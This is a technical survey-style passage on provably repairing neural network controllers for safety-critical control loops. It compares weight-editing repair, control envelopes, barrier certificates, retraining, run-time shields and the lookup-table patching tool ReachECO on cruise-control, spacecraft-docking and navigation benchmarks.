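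The earlier two-unit controller, u = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) with x = −v/10 − 1, brakes at 50 m/s² when the car is closing at 5 m/s. Only the first unit is active at that speed, so raising its constant from 1 to 1.1 would increase the braking to 60 m/s². In an ordinary network, this edit also moves the unit's switch-off point from v = 0 to v = 1 m/s. In the two-copy version, the unit still switches off at v = 0, but the braking there drops abruptly from 10 m/s² to zero.

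The same method can enforce a requirement on all of the infinitely many inputs in a polytope by imposing it only at the corners of the linear regions inside. Finding those regions is practical for sets with one or two dimensions, so the method suits the braking car but not a full box of four-variable spacecraft states.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keep the repaired network as a single ordinary network. They add constraints that fix which units are active at each point of interest, so the output there is linear in the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones. If all corners of a box have the same active units, the network is linear on the box, so constraining the output at the corners constrains it throughout the box. The extra constraints make the repair problem solvable in polynomial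 time, but they can rule out a valid repair.

An edit can still affect distant inputs. Raising the constant to 1.1 in the ordinary two-unit network adds 10 m/s² to the output at every closing speed, so a car whose gap is already opening at 0.5 m/s now brakes at 5 m/s². Tao and colleagues call the loss of previously correct behaviour *drawdown*. Choosing the smallest edit reduces drawdown but does not rule it out.

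More recent work still focuses on the outputs of a single network. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds a classifier's internal features over all inputs similar to a given one, then uses a solver to find the smallest suitable change to the last layer. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a specification. The question is whether there is a change such that every input gives a permitted output. If the new values come from a finite grid, this form places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. The paper conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class.

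### Why correct outputs do not make the loop safe

All these methods need a specification of which outputs are correct, and a failed reachability proof does not directly provide one. For example, no output is correct in the state where the coasting car's proof fails.

Even a sensible requirement can have unwanted effects over many steps. Under the patched two-unit controller, a car that starts 10 metres behind another at the same speed brakes at 20 m/s² for one step. The gap then grows at 2 m/s, and because it is growing, the controller does nothing more. After 95 seconds, the car is 200 metres behind and no longer following the one in front, even though every output satisfies the engineer's requirement.

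Repairing individual outputs makes the loop safe only if the permitted outputs already account for everything that can happen later. One way to find such outputs is to prove a *control envelope*, a rule that defines the permitted actions in each state and guarantees safety for every controller that follows it.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn envelopes into requirements for neural networks. They use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that interact with continuous motion. In their cruise-control example, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only under certain conditions. A proof assistant checks that no sequence of permitted choices, however long, leads to a collision, either at a step or between steps. Their method, VerSAILLE,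 then derives a formula that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. If the network satisfies this formula at every state the envelope covers, the loop is safe for all time.

For the braking car, the envelope can require every action to preserve the stopping condition. As long as the car is still closing in after the step, this means

p + 0.1v + 0.005a > (v + 0.1a)²/200.

At p = 9 and v = −40, the condition gives a > 72.5, the same limit that the continuation game took five steps to reach.

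Standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, so they can't handle the square in this formula directly. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, replaces the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations and passes the result to a standard verifier. When the verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic takes the surrounding region where the network is linear and checks the original formula there exactly. It can list every region in which the network violates the envelope. With their tool, NCubeV, Teuber and colleagues proved an aircraft collision-avoidance system safe for all time in some scenarios and listed the failing regions in others.

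REASSURE and the weight-editing methods can repair a control loop if they are given an envelope, which specifies the outputs to enforce. But somebody has to find and prove the envelope first, and for most plants that is as hard as finding the losing set. The check also covers states that the controller never reaches from its initial set, so a controller can fail it and still be safe in use.

### Certificates

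A *barrier certificate* also reduces safety over many steps to conditions on single steps, but it applies to one particular controller. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and
- B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every step from a safe state x to its successor x′, with a fixed λ between 0 and 1.

If B is zero or negative at one reading, the third condition keeps it zero or negative at the next, so the system is never in an unsafe state at a reading. For the car that always brakes fully, one choice of B is v²/200 − p + 0.01 when v is negative and 0.01 − p otherwise. Full braking never increases this function, so with λ = 1 it proves safety for every start with at least a centimetre to spare.

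Few plants have such a simple formula, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. A verifier checks the three conditions, and any counterexamples go back into training. According to Kresse and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues (2024) trained a controller together with a Lyapunov-barrier certificate. Such a certificate also proves that the system reaches its goal, because its Lyapunov part decreases along every trajectory until the system arrives. The verifier does not need to search over many steps, but it has to check the certificate as well as the controller.

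Certificates can also be repaired locally. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, consider a certified controller that meets a new, permanent obstacle after deployment. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate outside it. Inside the box, they try three repairs in turn:

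1. Keep the controller and change only the last layer of the certificate. The conditions are linear in these weights, so a linear program can find them. The program checks a finite grid of states, with safety margins large enough to cover the states in between.
2. If no such weights exist, adjust the controller inside the box by gradient descent and solve the linear program again after each change.
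3. If this also fails, train a new controller and certificate for the box alone.

The old and new certificates must also be compatible at the edge of the box. Lv and colleagues use reachability analysis to find the states where trajectories enter and leave the box, then check that the certificate's value does not rise above the permitted limit at either crossing.

The method succeeded on all four small control problems tested, each with five added obstacles. In the first problem, repairing the system for the first obstacle took 68 seconds, compared with 1,516 seconds for retraining from scratch. For the second and third obstacles, the repairs took about 14 seconds each, while retraining failed to produce a certified controller within two hours. After all five obstacles, the average reward across the four problems had fallen by 16.2%.

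When Lv and colleagues shrank the box to 60% of its default size in two of the problems, the repair failed, probably because too little room remained to steer around the obstacle. At 140%, only local retraining worked, and it took up to 14 minutes. The plants move in discrete steps, so the certificates do not cover the states between readings.

### Retraining on failures

Retraining can use the same training software that produced the controller and does not need a special architecture. Kresse and colleagues built a retraining loop for the braking car, adapted from a 2022 method in which Yang and colleagues repair networks using one-step reachable sets. Each round has three stages:

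1. Reachability analysis finds the states from which the controller's next step enters the losing set.
2. These states join the training data with full braking as the target action.
3. The controller trains on a mixture, half from these failures and half from safe steps of the original controller, to preserve its other behaviour.

The analysis then runs again. The one-step method depends on knowing the losing set. Half the training data comes from the original controller, but each round of training can still change actions anywhere.

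Such a loop also has no general guarantee of finishing. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) show this in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* with a model that has only one parameter, θ. The model outputs θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and θ should be as small as possible. For example, θ could be the distance at which a car starts to brake, and x the distance it needs to stop.

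The right answer is θ = 1. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier might return the counterexample x = 1/6, and the smallest repair is then θ = 1/6. The next counterexamples might be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3. Each repair fixes the latest failure, but if the sequence continues, θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. If the verifier always returned the worst violation, it would return x = 1 immediately, and the first repair would be correct.

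Boetius and colleagues prove that using the worst violation guarantees termination for linear models and, if the permitted inputs form a box, for single ReLU units. They also construct a network with unbounded inputs for which the process can run forever. They leave the question open for ordinary networks with bounded inputs. In their experiments, verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample caused no practical problems. On the larger networks, these verifiers usually led to a faster repair despite needing more rounds, because finding the worst violation took so long. ReachECO cannot go through endless rounds because it has only finitely many controllers to rule out.

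An engineer who does not know the right actions can change the reward instead. STLGym (2022), by Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, calculates rewards from *signal temporal logic*, a language for requirements such as "the gap is always positive". Manganaris and colleagues explain that each formula has a *robustness* score, which measures how far a run is from violating it. For the gap requirement, the score is the smallest gap in the run. In the first braking-car example, braking at once scores 2 metres and coasting for one step scores 0.

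In Kresse and colleagues' version for the braking car, the reward at every step is the smallest gap so far, divided by 100. The controller gets a higher reward for keeping a larger margin, even in runs without a collision. This requires no losing set, but the score uses only the states at the readings in sampled runs. A high score proves nothing about other starting states, and the new reward can change the controller's behaviour everywhere.

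Newer methods take the training signal from other sources. According to Kresse and colleagues, a 2025 method by Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger monitors the system while it runs and fine-tunes the controller on what the monitor detects. Set-based training, covered earlier, makes a later proof more likely to succeed. In both cases the controller still has to pass verification.

### Changing one failed run

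Lu and colleagues introduced *causal repair* in 2023. The method starts from a single recorded failure and searches for changes in the controller's behaviour that would have prevented the failure. For the coasting car, one such change is to brake at 80 m/s² at the start. The search doesn't require a losing set or an analysis of all starting states.

As Kresse and colleagues point out, the guarantee applies only to the analysed failure. The recorded car was 9 metres behind and closing at 40 m/s. If it brakes at 80 m/s² in the first step, it is 5.4 metres behind at the next reading and needs 5.12 metres to stop. A car closing at 41 m/s from 9 metres would be 5.3 metres behind and need 5.445 metres, so the same action would not prevent a crash. ReachECO tests each new action on a whole box of states, which would reveal the second crash if the box included both cars' states.

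### Overriding the controller at run time

A *shield* leaves the controller unchanged and replaces its action whenever that action would be unsafe. The shield can use a table computed in advance or search for safe actions while the system runs. It works with any controller, including one that changes after deployment, because its safety argument does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions. A circuit patch, by contrast, stores corrections to one controller and becomes invalid if that controller is retrained.

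The drawback is that the system has to check its actions for as long as it operates. Corsi and colleagues (2024) reduce this checking by verifying the controller beforehand and activating the shield only in regions where the verification did not establish safety. In a 2025 design by Maderbacher and colleagues, a fast controller may act only inside a region from which a proof guarantees recovery, and a more cautious controller takes over elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues describe both designs as related to their own patch, which is in effect a shield that covers only a few cells and stores all its decisions in advance. The patch needs no safety calculations or backup controller during operation.

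A permanent repair is more worthwhile the more often the system meets the same danger. Lv and colleagues compared their certificate repair with a shield over 200 runs. With three new obstacles in the first control problem, the shield intervened 1,354 times, took 573 seconds of computation and succeeded in 97% of the runs. The repair took 96 seconds in total, and every run succeeded. The shield took about 2.9 seconds per run, so its total computation time passed the repair's after about 33 runs. In another problem with two obstacles, this took about 180 runs. The shield would therefore need less computation for an obstacle that soon disappears, and Lv and colleagues recommend shields for such temporary changes.

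## What the repair experiments measured

Kresse and colleagues ran ReachECO on nine differentiable weightless controllers (DWCs): five for the braking car, three for a docking spacecraft and one for a car steering past two obstacles. All nine received a safety certificate, one without needing repair. They compared ReachECO with established repair methods only in the braking study.

### Five cruise controllers

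The five controllers trained for 200,000 steps on a reward that favours gentle driving. A step earns 10 points if the car coasts and nothing if it brakes or accelerates as hard as it can. The car loses 2,000 points for a collision and 800 for falling more than 200 metres behind. Despite these penalties, all five crashed often. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated runs per controller, before and after repair.

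| Controller | Runs with a collision, before | Mean reward, before | Runs with a collision, after | Mean reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 2,440 | 0% | 3,943 |
| 2 | 33.4% | 1,957 | 0% | 3,916 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 3,183 | 0% | 3,895 |
| 4 | 29.8% | 2,091 | 0% | 3,798 |
| 5 | 22.1% | 2,499 | 0% | 3,754 |

The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, almost entirely because the collisions stopped. If a crashed run of controller 1 scores about −2,000, its other runs must have averaged about 3,970 before the repair, since 0.744 × 3,970 − 0.256 × 2,000 is about 2,440. After the repair, the average was 3,943, so the extra braking reduced the reward by less than 1%. The same calculation gives a reduction of less than 1% for the other four controllers.

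A controller could also avoid collisions by dropping far behind the other car. The repaired controllers do not seem to do this, because their rewards typically vary by only 40 to 50 points from run to run, and falling more than 200 metres behind even once would reduce the reward by 800 points.

The certificates are stronger evidence than the simulations. In every case the forward pass reached a fixed point within its limit of 200 steps, which proves safety for all time. The proofs cover about 96% of the states in which the car is closing in and can still stop. The remaining 4% lie along the edge of the losing set, where a box of states would also include some from which the car can no longer stop in time.

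### How much it helps to know the losing set

For cars that start up to 30 metres behind, Kresse and colleagues measured how long verification and repair took with different amounts of information about the losing set. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the five controllers.

| Information about the losing set | Actions the search may try | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the collision states | 11 | 163 ± 103 |
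| Additions during the repair | 11 | 29 ± 20 |
| Additions during the repair | Full braking only | 5 ± 1 |
| A partial set computed in advance | 11 | 11 ± 5 |
| The exact formula | 11 | 3 ± 1 |

Learning the losing set during the repair made it more than five times as fast. Restricting the search to full braking cut the time further, to close to that with the exact formula. For most plants, an engineer has neither an exact formula nor a manoeuvre that is always the safest, so 29 seconds is the more relevant figure for an unfamiliar problem of this size.

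With starting distances up to 100 metres, repair took 19 seconds using only full braking and 2 seconds using the formula and 11 actions. Repairs with the formula and 11 actions also changed fewer cells, an average of 91 out of 6,724 instead of 153. Most of the changed cells were near the edge of the losing set, even when the tool had to find that edge itself. The runs with the formula also had more actions to choose from, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

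The formula helped even the runs that did not receive it, because Kresse and colleagues used it to restrict the initial set to boxes from which the car can still stop. Without the formula, an engineer might include a box from which no controller can stop the car in time, and ReachECO would then return "unknown". The engineer would have to shrink the initial set and try again, perhaps several times. The reported times do not include this work.

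### Compared with retraining and other patches

The next table compares ReachECO with four other methods for starting distances up to 100 metres. "States changed" is the share of states in which the repair changes the controller's action, and the last column gives the average size of the change over all the states compared.

| Method | Controller | Uses the exact losing set for repair | Certified | Time (s) | States changed | Average change (m/s²) |
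|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | DWC | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% | 3.6 |
| Retraining with BBReach | DWC | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% | 32.4 |
| Retraining with NCubeV | ReLU | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 3.6 |
| REASSURE patch with NCubeV | ReLU | yes | not checked | 88 | 1.2% | 0.3 |
| ReachECO, full braking only | DWC | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% | 5.7 |
| STLGym | ReLU | no | no | 47 | 41.4% | 15.1 |

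The comparison with BBReach is the fairest, because both methods start from the same five controllers and use the same reachability software and losing set. Retraining also produced certified controllers. But although half of the training data came from the original controller's safe behaviour, retraining changed the action in nearly every state, by about a third of full braking on average. Kresse and colleagues do not report rewards for the retrained controllers, so it is unclear how much worse they drive.

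Retraining with NCubeV changed the controller's output in almost half of the states, but the average change was the same as with ReachECO. The count in the table makes NCubeV look worse than it was because it includes every change larger than a millionth of full braking, and retraining a ReLU network tends to cause many tiny changes. NCubeV's proof also covers every state from which the car can still stop, including those along the edge that ReachECO's initial set leaves out.

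The large difference in time is partly due to the verifiers. ReachECO only has to look up one action per box and runs its reachability analysis on a graphics processor, while NCubeV has to analyse a whole ReLU network. When Teuber and colleagues, who developed NCubeV, tested it on a cruise controller, a single check took between 47 and 300 seconds on a laptop processor, and a retraining loop needs a new check in every round.

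#### The patch without a certificate

The REASSURE patch made the smallest changes, but for only one network, the four-layer ReLU controller of Teuber and colleagues. That network crashed in 12.7% of its runs before repair, about as often as the best of the five DWCs. Because the network had fewer faults to correct, we cannot tell from the table whether REASSURE or ReachECO makes smaller repairs to the same controller.

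Kresse and colleagues could not certify the patched network because NCubeV does not support its architecture. However, NCubeV had listed every region where the original network violated the control envelope, and Fu and Li prove that their patches enforce the required output in each repaired region. They also prove that correct regions stay correct if the patch's support network falls off steeply enough. These results suggest that the patched network satisfies the envelope, which would make the car safe for all time, but nobody has checked whether the slope used in this patch is steep enough.

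The patches also differ in size. REASSURE added 2,350 floating-point parameters, or about 75,000 bits if each takes 32. When ReachECO had the losing set, its patches used an average of 129 lookup tables, which together hold about 8,300 bits and need no multiplication.

#### Retraining with a new reward

STLGym started from the same ReLU network and trained it for another 200,000 steps in each of five runs. Kresse and colleagues tested each run at ten points during training and found collisions in every test. In some runs the reward also fell sharply. The test cars started just outside the losing set, where a small error can cause a crash, which made the test harder than the one for the five DWCs. Some of these starting states may lie in the 4% that ReachECO's certificates do not cover. STLGym also had some help from the formula, which was used to start a tenth of its training episodes near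 the edge of the losing set.

An earlier experiment by Teuber and colleagues suggests that retraining can work better when guided by a verifier. Their network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its possible inputs. They trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in regions where NCubeV had found violations, and repeated the process once. NCubeV then certified the network as safe over an unlimited time horizon, except at gaps of up to 8 centimetres with relative velocities between −2 and 0.1 m/s, which a simple emergency brake could handle.

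The same paper shows how hard this task is for reachability tools that have to bound an ordinary network. Teuber and colleagues gave four such tools a starting region that covered only 0.009% of the states NCubeV had checked. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR could not prove anything about it. The fourth, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. ReachECO's proofs for all time therefore depend heavily on using a type of controller whose actions need no bounding.

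### Docking a spacecraft

In the docking task, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches its target. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that reachability analysis gave no formal guarantees on this task, although two other methods did. In the 2026 competition, no tool could prove that the supplied controller obeys the limit for 40 seconds.

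Kresse and colleagues enlarged the initial set so that both position coordinates range from 70 to 120 metres instead of 70 to 106. They also followed the spacecraft to the target, which took more than 850 control steps of one second each. By the end, every part of the computed set had safely entered the goal, so these proofs also show that the spacecraft arrives.

They trained three DWCs and simulated each one 1,000 times from the initial set and 1,000 times from the circle where training runs had started, 130 metres from the target. The table gives the results before repair and the size of the repair.

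| Controller | Safe runs from the initial set | Safe runs from the circle | Cells changed | Lookup tables in the patch | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 | 6,400 | 1.09 |

Controller 2 passed without changes, but it breaks the speed limit in 4.4% of the runs from the circle. Its certificate is correct because the failing runs start outside the certified initial set. An engineer who relies on such a certificate therefore has to make sure that the spacecraft always begins its approach inside that set.

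Controller 3 needed by far the largest repair. Its 3,309 repaired cells make up only about 0.0005% of the grid's 690 million, and most of them lie close to the docking point. This percentage understates the repair, because the spacecraft never enters most of the grid. Kresse and colleagues do not say what share of the cells it does enter were changed. In hardware, the patch nearly doubles the size of the original circuit, which has about 6,900 lookup tables. Kresse and colleagues suggest that a compiler could shrink such patches by exploiting patterns among the repaired cells.

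To measure the benefit of reachability analysis, they also estimated the size of a patch that corrects every safe cell from which the controller could break the speed limit in one step, whether or not the spacecraft ever reaches it. This patch would need at least 92,000 lookup tables for controller 1, 87,000 for controller 2 and 120,000 for controller 3. Knowing which states are reachable therefore saves much hardware. But few engineers would build the larger patch, and they did not test retraining or any other practical alternative on this task.

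The competition's own controller remains unverified. It is an ordinary network with tanh units, which ReachECO cannot repair because it has no policy cells. Replacing it with a DWC lowers the average reward only slightly, from 3.10 to between 2.99 and 3.07 for the three DWCs after repair. An engineer can therefore get a certificate from ReachECO for this task, but only if they are free to change the type of controller.

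Mandal and colleagues had already proved both safety and arrival for a version of this task in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024). A single certificate worked only for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each coordinate. For larger regions, they trained a sequence of controllers, each with its own certificate. Each controller brings the spacecraft into the region where the next one takes over. Five controllers were enough for starting positions up to 11 metres away, and the fastest of five trials took 5.7 hours.

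ReachECO handled much longer approaches in about an hour or less, but the times are not directly comparable. The 5.7 hours include training the controllers, while ReachECO's times start from a trained controller. Mandal and colleagues' starting region also surrounds the target, whereas Kresse and colleagues' lies on one side of it. But ReachECO also checks the speed limit between readings, while Mandal and colleagues' certificates apply to a discrete-time model.

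### A failure that no simulation found

The third task adapts the competition's navigation benchmark. A car starts somewhere in a square one metre wide, moving at just under 1 m/s, and has to get past two rectangular obstacles, the first about two to three metres ahead. Kresse and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of the trained controller without a collision, but the proof failed at the third control step, around the time the car reaches the first obstacle. ReachECO changed 39 of the 40,000 policy cells in 42 seconds, and the repaired controller passed verification. The patch added 76 lookup tables to a circuit of about 2,000.

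If 0.3% of the starting states led to a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of 1,000 random runs would end in one. Ruling out failure rates above 0.001% with 95% confidence would require about 300,000 runs without a collision.

Real faults can stay hidden in this way. Teuber and colleagues trained a controller to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and it completed 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. Verification then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulator drew gusts at random and was extremely unlikely to produce a sequence that would cause a crash. The car faces no wind, so only an unusual starting state could expose a hidden fault in its controller.

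The failure may also be spurious, because the bounds on the car's motion are loose. In each time segment between readings, the tool allows the car to move in any direction at its top speed, whatever its heading. At 1 m/s, this widens the bounds by about 10 centimetres on every side with ten segments per step, and by about 1 centimetre with 100. Wrapping the states in axis-aligned boxes adds more unreachable states whenever the car turns.

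One could test whether the failure was spurious by simulating many runs from the part of the initial set that leads to the failing boxes, or by dividing that part into smaller boxes and repeating the proof. Kresse and colleagues report neither test. If the failure was spurious, ReachECO changed a controller that was already safe in order to make its safety provable. That may be worthwhile for a certificate, but they report no rewards for this task, so the change's effect on driving is unknown.

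The result is also of little use for comparing ReachECO with the competition's tools, because those tools verified the original navigation benchmark. The original has one obstacle instead of two, its robot starts from rest in a square only 0.2 metres wide, and its controller acts every 0.2 seconds instead of every second.

### Larger systems

The three plants have two to four state variables each, and their motion under a constant action follows a known formula. Kresse and colleagues used these formulas to derive separate bounds for each plant, so an engineer with a different plant would have to derive new bounds or connect ReachECO to a general reachability tool. They call higher-dimensional systems the most important remaining challenge.

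Training is not the main obstacle. On the simulated humanoid, Kresse and Lampert reduced their DWCs from 1,024 lookup tables per layer to 256, and the median reward fell only from 6,100 to 5,700. But a smaller circuit does not make the proof easier, because the number of policy cells stays the same. Coarser thresholds would reduce that number but give the controller less information about the state.

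The experiments also leave open how often ReachECO fails to find a repair, since it never returned "unknown" for any of the nine controllers. The braking car always had a safe manoeuvre to fall back on, and for docking, Kresse and colleagues supplied a backup controller that worked. A crowded environment, where different states need conflicting manoeuvres, would be a harder test of the search and of how the tool combines its constraints.
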